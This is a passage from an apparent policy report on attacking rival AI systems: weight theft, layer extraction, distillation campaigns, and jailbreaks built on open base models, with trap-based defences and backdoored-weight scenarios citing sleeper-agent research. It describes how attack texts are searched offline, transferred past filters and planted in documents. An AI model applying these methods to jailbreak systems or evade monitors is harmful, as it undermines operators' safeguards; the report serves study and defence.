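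FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold would make little sense here. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 2.3 per cent, an adversary that attacked 100 systems would have about a 90 per cent chance of compromising at least one, if the outcomes were independent. Against a single command system, a 2.3 per cent success rate might be useless, because a failed attempt could alert the operator. A test would therefore need to measure how many attempts the adversary could make before someone noticed.

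It would also need to count refusals as possible damage, whereas a misuse test would count the same refusals as a success for the safeguards. Gleave says investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help with the analysis. Nobody arranged those refusals, but an adversary might try to cause them by planting text that sets off a rival's filters during a crisis.

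## Stolen weights, partial extraction and imitation models

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do anything with them that researchers do with an open model's. Without the weights, an attacker might still recover a small part of the model through its public interface, or train an imitation on its answers. US companies and officials have made detailed public accusations about imitation, but far less is known about theft.

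### How well companies protect their weights

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and assigns each class a security level (SL), the protection a company would need to stop most attackers of that class.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
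|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

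Outsiders can only estimate which security level each company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on data centres and model weights, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers a personal estimate. SL5 still appears to be a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for it, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national programme to achieve it.

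These levels measure protection against copying. RAND left out protection against tampering, so a high level doesn't show how hard it would be for an intruder to steer the running model, although many of the same defences would help prevent this.

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a state or rival company appears to have been publicly confirmed. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

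### What a thief gains

The more obvious gain is a capable model that the thief can run without restrictions. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, as reported elsewhere. Running a stolen copy would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know how the model's layers fit together, but might be able to infer this from the weights. Directional ablation or fine-tuning could then remove the copy's refusals. This is misuse of a stolen tool rather than counter-AI, because the owner's service would continue as before.

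The thief also gains an exact copy of the model that the rival is using, which can help with counter-AI. In the transfer experiments described earlier, attacks often failed because the surrogate differed from the target. Akar's refusal strings, for example, worked far better on the models used to build them than on related ones. If the surrogate is a stolen copy, it is identical to the target, at least at first.

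A stolen copy of the model also lets an attacker test texts without the rival seeing the failures. Suppose one candidate text in 1,000 has the effect the attacker wants. Without a copy, the attacker would have to send an average of 1,000 texts to the rival's service to find one, and any of them could expose the attempt. An attacker with the stolen weights can run the same search on its own machines and send only the text that worked.

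A twin helps most when the attacker gets no feedback from the rival's system. Someone who plants a document for an intelligence-analysis model may never see the resulting summary. With a twin, they could run the model on similar material 100 times and count how often the summary leaves out the important paragraph. Repeated runs are needed because a model's output is usually partly random.

### Why the twin may mislead the thief

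A text that works on the stolen copy still has to work on the complete system the rival is running. The chance that it will is:

P = a × b × c × d

Here a is the chance that the text works on the copy, b that it also works on the version of the model now in use, c that it still works alongside the operator's own instructions and tools, and d that it also gets past the filters and monitors. Each chance assumes that the text has passed the earlier steps. With invented values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their product P is 0.108, so a text that works nine times in ten on the copy would work about once in nine attempts on the real system.

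Updates lower b because the thief's copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the owner retrains or replaces the model. A light update might not lower b much. Erasing Llama-3's refusal direction still worked on the version hardened against jailbreaks, although attack text that Huang and colleagues built on the original model succeeded much less often on the hardened one.

Some users may also update slowly. One arrangement RAND considers is on-premises deployment, in which an outside organisation runs the model on its own machines. A government department that had spent months approving one version might keep it for years, and a stolen copy would still exactly match the model in use.

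The operator's hidden text also affects c. RAND already recommends adding a private prefix before each user's prompt at SL2. Such text can have a large effect, as it did for the edited Llama 2 models. The thief can't read the hidden text from the weights, but could write many plausible versions and keep only the inputs that work with most of them. The search would be harder but still possible. The thief would have more difficulty guessing which other documents the system will read at the same time, or which tools it can use.

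Filters and monitors determine d. RAND recommends detecting hostile inputs starting at SL3 and checking outputs starting at SL4. A filter that runs as a separate model could block a text that worked on the copy, and the thief could not test for this offline without also stealing the filter. Probes that read the main model's activations give less protection, because the thief can compute the same activations and train a similar probe to practise against.

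Filters may not flag harmless-looking text meant to make a model overlook a report. The thief's main difficulty with this kind of sabotage would probably be that it doesn't know the surrounding system.

### Whether interpretability research makes theft more useful

Published interpretability research generally matters little to a thief who wants to remove a stolen model's refusals. The thief already has the most valuable thing, the model, and can remove refusals by fine-tuning it. Ablation might save a few weeks, but that would rarely matter to a state.

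Ablation would matter more if someone published the stolen weights, because many people with little money or expertise would then have both the model and a cheap way to remove its refusals. But a frontier model can take up terabytes of storage, so most of these people would struggle to run it, let alone edit it.

The argument is weaker when the thief wants to attack the original, because interpretability might help the thief use the copy to find effective inputs. In the most relevant experiments, researchers attacked the same model they had studied. Adding the refusal signal to GCG, the token-swapping search, helped greatly in Huang's test but very little in Ball's.

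Both experiments concerned refusal, but a saboteur might want a model to overlook a report or trust a false one. The saboteur could compute a steering vector for that behaviour and search for text that imitates the vector, as Akar did for answers in German. With the weights, they could also search directly for text that produces the desired mistake, without finding any internal representation of it. The two methods need to be compared directly on such a task, and none of the studies described so far does this.

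On present evidence, published research could make a stolen copy somewhat more useful for counter-AI, but the theft itself matters far more. A thief with the weights and no interpretability papers could still run the model, retrain it and search for inputs offline. Someone with the papers and no weights could do none of this to a closed model. (RAND covers the protection of research findings in a separate study, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.)

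### Recovering a single layer

An outsider can sometimes obtain part of a closed model through the ordinary customer interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last weight matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They also found the length of gpt-3.5-turbo's final activation and estimated that recovering its whole last matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder.

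This matrix converts the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here h is the final activation, W is the matrix and z is the list of scores from which the model calculates its token probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. For example, if a model had three tokens and W turned the activation (h₁, h₂) into the scores (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂), the third score would always be the sum of the other two. Someone who saw enough sets of scores would notice the pattern and conclude that the activation has only two numbers. The activations of ada and babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

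Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix only "up to symmetries", because different internal numbers can produce the same scores. In the example, h = (2, 3) gives the scores (2, 3, 5). Doubling every weight applied to the first number and halving that number changes the activation to (1, 3) but leaves the scores the same. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell which version the company uses.

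One layer is far from enough for steering. The matrix converts the model's final activation into token scores, but the weights that compute that activation are in the earlier layers. The attacker therefore can't run the model or record activations from its middle layers, where researchers usually find the refusal direction. If a service returned every token's score, the attacker could use the matrix to work out the final activation, up to the same ambiguity. But they would learn nothing about the model's next token beyond what the scores already show.

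The result makes one scenario from an earlier section more realistic. Lee and colleagues used the last matrices of related models to transfer steering vectors between them, so an attacker might combine a recovered matrix with a similar open model. But the recovered matrix may use different internal coordinates from the real one, in which case a steering vector fitted to it would also be in the wrong coordinates. The attacker would also need write access to use the vector.

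### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another's answers, recovers none of the original's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when developers collect a competitor's answers in bulk, against its terms of use.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Later that year, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

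Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised the Alibaba figure and extended the accusations to seven developers. The table combines the report's figures, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), with the February breakdown in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). All the counts come from Anthropic.

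| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | more than 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | more than 12.1 million |
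| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July 2026 | more than 3.4 million |

US officials have made similar accusations. In July 2026, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had used answers from Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese developers, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

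Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of collecting its models' hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026), OpenAI said that Moonshot had used carefully designed prompts and had not hacked its systems or breached a database, so by OpenAI's account this was not a theft of weights.

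### How strong the evidence is

The accused companies have said little in the coverage of these claims. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* notes that the Chinese government had earlier called such accusations "groundless". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some independent researchers were also sceptical, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

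Some evidence comes from outside the companies that made the accusations. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with training on Claude's output, but the web also contains many conversations with Claude, so a model could pick up the name without a secret campaign.

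OpenAI recorded the busiest days of the Moonshot campaign on 24 and 25 July, but Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July. Answers collected on those days can't have helped train the original K3, although the campaign reportedly began on 1 July. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. These problems with the dates don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were used to train which others.

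Large-scale collection seems likely, given that several companies and agencies report it. How much it contributed to the finished models is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much of it the company used or how much its model improved.

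### Whether an imitation can serve as a surrogate

An imitation model could help with counter-AI if attacks built on it also worked on the original. The imitator would then have a surrogate with full white-box access. If it published the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, everyone else would have the same access.

Ordinary distillation does not directly train the two models to work alike inside. In a simple version, training tries to minimise:

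loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the original model's answer, and p is the probability that the imitation gives to that answer. The sum runs over all the collected pairs. For two pairs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and training is meant to lower it by making both answers more likely. The formula doesn't use the original's activations, which the imitator can't see.

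A text attack can work even if the two models' internal numbers differ, as long as the same text misleads both. But attack texts are often unlike the prompts in a distillation campaign, so the imitator has little data showing how the original responds to them. The two models could give nearly identical answers to programming questions and still react differently to an unusual string or a misleading document.

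The best evidence that an imitation model can help attack its target is Angell and colleagues' experiment on open models. Training a surrogate on 52,000 harmless answers made it more like its target and improved the transfer of jailbreaks. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is about 2,900 times that number. But most of the increase in similarity came early in training, so the extra data may not make the imitation a much better surrogate.

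The accused developers collected answers to improve their products, so the resulting models may be poor surrogates. The agencies say that DeepSeek and Moonshot each drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and a model trained on all four might not closely resemble any of them. Developers may also copy the models that are easiest to extract from. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. A model trained on Opus would be a less reliable guide to Fable than one trained on Fable itself.

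Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. If it is correct, someone who studied refusal in the imitation would mostly learn about whatever safety training the imitator had added. Attacks might still transfer, as they did in Angell's experiment, where the surrogates kept their own refusals.

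Researchers could test this by building attacks on K3 and on an unrelated open model of similar ability, then comparing how often each set works on Claude. If K3 is a good surrogate for Claude in particular, its attacks should outperform the other model's by more on Claude than on other companies' models. Anthropic could also run the same harmless prompts through Claude and K3 and compare their activations using Angell's measure of similarity. Without such results, it is reasonable to expect some benefit from imitation, but not to assume that an imitation is equivalent to a stolen copy.

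### Altering the answers that an imitator collects

A company that trains its model on a rival's outputs also gives the rival a way to influence that model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or inconsistent styles, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies say a provider can alter the answers without notice in confirmed cases.

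A provider that altered its answers to make a rival's model worse would be engaging in counter-AI. It would need no access to the rival's weights and no interpretability research, because the rival would be putting the altered answers into its own training data. The agencies also say the Chinese developers check the quality of what they collect to detect such defences, which limits the method. A provider could also harm honest customers by mistaking them for distillers.

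The changes would also make the imitation a worse surrogate, since it would learn from answers the original doesn't normally give. In some cases they could affect the rival's customers immediately. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, any answers Anthropic altered during that time would have gone straight to Moonshot's users.

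## Rival systems built on open-weight models

If a rival builds its system on a public model, an attacker can download the same model without stealing any weights, read its activations and test attacks on it in private. The rival may have trained its copy further on private data, and will usually have added its own instructions and filters. The public model is therefore less useful to the attacker than a stolen copy of the rival's version, but usually more useful than a model from an unrelated developer.

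### Who builds on open models

The best-known military example is ChatBIT, a Chinese research project. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions. Two belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. According to The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters story, the researchers adapted Meta's Llama 2 13B to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Mobile World Live reports that Meta rejects the claim that such chatbots have military applications.

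The paper describes a tool but doesn't show that any military unit used it. Its base model, Llama 2 13B, was also weak by then, well below the original GPT-4. But the case shows that a licence does little to prevent military use. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid such use but are hard to enforce. The researchers named their base model, which is important for counter-AI because anyone can download and study it.

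Western companies use Chinese open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One case can't show how common this is, but the incentive to use these models is growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

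### Which models an attacker can download

An organisation loses less by building on open models when they are close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag between that date and the day in question was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

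The lag seems longer for cyberattack skills. The UK's AISI estimated it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

The table shows some of the scores from Epoch's May comparison. Each is uncertain by several points.

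| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | US | closed | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | US | closed | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | US | closed | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | US | closed | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | open | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | China | closed | 149.1 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | China | open | 146.6 |
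| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | open | 146.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | open | 140.8 |

The leading US models are closed, and most of the leading Chinese ones are open. A US agency can download Kimi K2.6 and study its internals, but a Chinese agency would have to steal Claude's weights to do the same. Published interpretability methods that need white-box access are therefore more useful to the United States at present.

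But this asymmetry depends on who published the model, not on who uses it. A Western company that runs GLM on its own servers is exposed to anyone who downloads GLM, including Chinese attackers. Z.ai also knows more about GLM than any outsider because it has the training data and earlier versions. A Chinese ministry that rents Qwen 3.6 Plus from Alibaba has much the same protection as a customer of Claude because neither model's weights are public.

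### Attacks built on the public base model

Many organisations fine-tune an open model for their own task before using it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether text attacks built on the open model still work on the fine-tuned version. Their attacker has the open chat model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but can't query the target or see its answers. This resembles Bastian's "hidden box", except that the attacker knows the base model.

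Tan and colleagues first used GCG, the token-swapping search, to build attack texts on several public models. The texts generally worked best on versions fine-tuned from the model used to build them. The researchers then tested whether the public model's activations could predict which texts would still work after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the public model on five datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics, and recorded which texts still worked on each version. They trained a simple classifier on the public model's activations and the results from four of the versions, then tested it on the fifth.

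For Llama-2-7B, the classifier was right about 75 per cent of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, even when the fifth version was the mathematics one, which differed from the other four. But if only a quarter of the texts still worked after fine-tuning, a classifier that always predicted failure would also be right 75 per cent of the time. In the main attack test, ordinary GCG texts built on this model worked on its fine-tuned versions for 24.4 per cent of requests, so this is a concern unless the classifier's data had a more even mix of successes and failures.

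Stronger evidence comes from using the classifiers to build attacks. Tan and colleagues had a search program score each candidate text by its effect on the public model's activations:

score = p + λ × (average of t₁, t₂, … )

Here p is how far the text moves the activations towards those typical of a successful jailbreak on the public model. Each t is how far it moves them towards those typical of texts that survived one of the attacker's own fine-tuned versions. The number λ sets how much survival counts. If λ is 0.5, a text with p = 4 and an average t of 1 scores 4.5, while one with p = 3 and an average t of 4 scores 5. The search ranks the second text higher, although the first has more effect on the public model.

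They tested the attack on 100 harmful requests and five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public models. For each target, the attacker used only the other four versions to guide the search. The table gives average success rates in per cent for six of the models, measured by HarmBench's classifier. AutoDAN uses a similar search but does not use internal activations, and SCAV uses activations but was not designed to predict survival.

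| Public model | AutoDAN on public model | SCAV on public model | Tan's attack on public model | AutoDAN with full access to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 28.0 | 69.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 | 26.2 | 62.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.4 | 36.8 | 75.8 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.2 | 42.6 | 67.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6 | 65.6 | 86.2 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 78.6 | 76.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 |

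Reading the public model's activations helped a great deal with the Llama models but much less with DeepSeek-7B, where AutoDAN already succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. In attacks on closed models, knowledge of a model's internals also added little when the safeguards were weak. The Chinese researchers built ChatBIT from Llama-2-13B, but none of the test versions was trained for military work, so the 62.6 per cent is only a rough guide to how ChatBIT would respond.

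The attack also still worked after other kinds of adaptation. Further training on human preferences lowered success from 69 to 62 per cent for one version of Llama-2-7B and from 83 to 70 per cent for one version of DeepSeek-7B. Compressing the weights made little difference. Texts built on the wrong public model did worse overall, but many combinations still succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, so an attacker who guessed the wrong base model could still have some success.

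This is the strongest evidence so far that interpretability can help someone attack a system they can't query. It comes from fairly old models with at most 13 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's. As in the other jailbreak tests, the attacker wrote the whole request, so the results don't show whether planted text could make a fine-tuned model overlook a report.

### When the operator adapts the model to resist attack

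Tan and colleagues propose that an operator make its copy less like the public model by secretly reordering and rescaling some of the weights before fine-tuning, in ways that cancel out and leave every answer the same. This cut their attack's success rate from 69.6 to 18.2 per cent on versions of Llama-2-7B and from 89.0 to 31.2 per cent on versions of DeepSeek-7B. The best of six existing defences lowered the Llama figure only to 54.6 per cent.

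It isn't obvious why this works so well. Before fine-tuning, the disguised model gives the same output as the public one for every prompt, so any text that works on one must work on the other. The rescaling presumably changes what fine-tuning does to the model, but the size of the effect is surprising. Another team should repeat the experiment before operators rely on the result.

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to defeat automated searches for attack text. They chose 100 rare strings as traps and trained the models so that text containing a trap looks promising to a search program but still gets a harmless answer. The program therefore tends to get stuck on useless texts. If it finds one that works, the text may contain a trap that the operator can recognise.

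One part of the training uses this penalty:

penalty = max(0, L_trap − L_other + m)

L measures how far the model is from giving the harmful answer, so an attacker's program searches for texts that lower it. L_trap is the value for a text with a trap, L_other is the value for a similar text without one, and m is a margin. If L_trap is 2.0, L_other is 1.8 and m is 0.4, the penalty is 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training reduces the penalty until L_trap is at least 0.4 lower than L_other, so that the trap text scores better in the attacker's search. Another part of the training keeps L_trap high enough that the model doesn't give the harmful answer.

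Du and colleagues tried an attack designed to transfer between models. In their main test, it succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B, 81 per cent to Vicuna-13B and 38 per cent to Llama-3-8B. Attack texts built on the ordinary versions never succeeded on the defended versions.

The paper's definition of success excludes any jailbreak whose text contains a trap. This probably matters little for texts built on the ordinary models, because nothing steered those searches towards the traps. It matters more when the attacker builds texts on the defended model. Of 1,500 such attempts, 124 (about 8 per cent) produced harmful answers, and 109 of those 124 texts contained traps. The remaining 15, about 1 per cent of all attempts, were both successful and unrecognised. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently because the fraction 0.01 was mistaken for a percentage.) The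 traps in the other 109 texts help an operator only if it checks for them and acts on what it finds.

Tan's targets had ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Du's had training designed to defeat this kind of search, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Du and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and they suggest that LoRA itself makes the old attack texts useless. They didn't test ordinary LoRA training, but Tan and colleagues did, and their attack still succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to Llama-3-8B. The trap training is therefore more likely than LoRA to be the reason the old texts failed.

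Du's attack was also weaker than Tan's. It appears to be the method that Tan and colleagues used as a comparison, which succeeded on 29.4 per cent of requests to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, compared with 75.8 per cent for their own attack. Nobody seems to have tried Tan's attack on a model with Du's defence. The defence also doesn't cover jailbreaks that rely on persuasion instead of an automated search, so an attacker could switch to those.

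### Political features in Chinese and American models

White-box access also lets an attacker look for behaviours it didn't know about. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internals of two pairs of models from different developers: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

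A crosscoder is a small network that learns one list of features to describe the activations of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version divides the list into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. It then tries to rebuild each model's activations:

x_A ≈ sum of f·d_A over the A-only and shared features

x_B ≈ sum of f·d_B over the B-only and shared features

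Here, f is how strongly a feature is active on a piece of text, and d_A and d_B are its directions in the two models. The researchers trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. An automated system then described the features, and the researchers picked out those that might be concerning.

Researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction produced something like propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. They also found narrower features about Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of "debt trap" diplomacy. Steering Llama with a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

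They checked these findings in three ways:

- They used a separately trained linear map to carry each feature into the other model, then had Claude Opus 4.1 compare the effects. All the political features received the top score for being specific to one model.
- They steered the two main features across 30 prompts. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.
- They asked about other countries while steering. The models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, so the features weren't about propaganda or national pride in general.

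The Communist Party feature appeared in every crosscoder training run, while the American one appeared in four of five. A similar Communist Party feature appeared in the DeepSeek model, but this isn't independent confirmation, because DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3-8B base. It could instead mean that developers who build on another company's weights inherit its political features.

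"Specific to one model" refers to how a model represents an idea. Llama may contain just as much information about Communist Party positions as Qwen without having a single direction that controls them. Most features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared features as another way to transfer a steering vector between models. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, so that it flatters and agrees with users, and found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to it. They then averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer matches. In the example they show, the resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

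Steering a rival's model this way would still need write access, but an attacker could use the political features to choose a target behaviour for a text attack. For a system built on Qwen, they could look for harmless-looking text that activates the Communist Party feature, hoping to make the system refuse or give a slanted answer. This is speculative, and the attacker could learn much of the same by asking the public model questions about China. Internal comparison is more valuable for behaviours nobody has thought to ask about. Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't expected to find a feature in gpt-oss-20b for refusing copyrighted material. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

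### Identifying the model and reaching its inputs

To use any of this, an attacker must first work out which model the rival runs. The ChatBIT researchers disclosed which model they used, but a military or intelligence agency would often keep this secret. Even if the attacker can query the system, asking it which model it is would be unreliable because models can misidentify themselves. Kimi K3, for example, tends to call itself Claude.

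There are few leading open models, so an attacker could build attack texts using each likely one and keep those that work on most of them. If an attack succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the attacker guesses the rival's base model correctly and 40 per cent when the guess is wrong, an attacker who guesses correctly half the time would average 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Tan's results for mismatched models make them plausible.

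The attacker also has to get text into the system. A military analysis tool probably has no public chat window, but a tool like ChatBIT is designed to process intelligence, and some of that material may come from sources an adversary can influence. The attacker could test a document on the public base model and then plant it in one of those sources. It would still have to guess the operator's instructions, as would an attacker who had stolen a model's weights.

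### Weights altered before release

The publisher of an open model could also attack a rival by altering the weights before the rival downloads them. It might train the model to give subtly bad answers on one topic, or to behave differently when a particular phrase appears. The publisher would need no access to the rival's servers, because the rival would install the altered model itself.

Several experiments suggest that this is technically possible. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models with hidden deceptive behaviour that persisted through later safety training. Tan's results show that at least one kind of weakness in a public model often survives fine-tuning by its users. Du's defence, though protective, is itself a hidden response to rare strings. It added an average of only 15.87 megabytes to each model and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of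 academic knowledge, by between 0.7 and 4.2 points. A user who checked only benchmark scores could easily miss a change of that size.

Evidence that any publisher has done this to harm a rival is much weaker. Apparently no one has publicly shown that the developer of a leading open model planted a hidden trigger for that purpose. An outside researcher, not DeepSeek, planted the text that gave users a way past DeepSeek R1's safeguards. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say whether the political features they found came from deliberate training or simply from the data. In either case, a Western company that uses Qwen to analyse news about Taiwan has reason to worry about slanted answers, but a political slant doesn't prove sabotage.

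The method also has drawbacks for the publisher. The publisher can't choose who downloads the model, so the alteration would also reach users in its own country. Anyone can examine the files, and the publisher can't recall them if someone discovers the change. The rival may also remove the alteration unintentionally when it fine-tunes the model.

Interpretability research could help users audit a model before they rely on it, and Jiralerspong and Bricken propose their method as a first screen for such audits. The method would probably miss a well-hidden trigger, though, because a crosscoder learns only from the text that researchers run through the models. If the trigger phrase never appears in that text, the crosscoder has no unusual activation to learn from.

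## Proposals for restricting or exempting interpretability research

Governments and companies could respond to the attacks described above by keeping some interpretability research secret. They could also exempt the field from any limits on other AI research, on the grounds that its findings are harmless without a rival's weights. The debate so far has been mostly general arguments. None of the policy papers and essays discussed here calls for a legal ban on publishing interpretability research, though some suggest voluntary secrecy.

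### Research cooperation between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research countries such as the United States and China could do together. They name four risks:

- The research could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
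- It could expose sensitive information, for example about a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then assessed four areas of work. Verification (ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and shared safety protocols seemed the most suitable for cooperation. Shared infrastructure and evaluations seemed harder, partly because joint testing can mean giving the other side privileged access to models. They don't conclude that countries should avoid either area.

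One of their historical examples is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Sharing the design was safe because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues did not assess interpretability, so applying their four risks to it is this report's own analysis. A joint study of an open model looks fairly safe. Both sides can already download the model, so the study gives neither side new access and exposes no secrets about it. It could still advance capabilities if understanding models better led to better training, and the side with less expertise would learn more.

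A joint study of a closed model is much riskier than sharing interpretability methods. The rival's researchers would need access to the model's activations, which they could also use to build attack texts directly on the target instead of on a surrogate. They would also learn about the model's design and any monitors inside it. Sharing methods is therefore more like agreeing on protocols, while a joint study is more like joint testing.

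### Interpretability as a national strength

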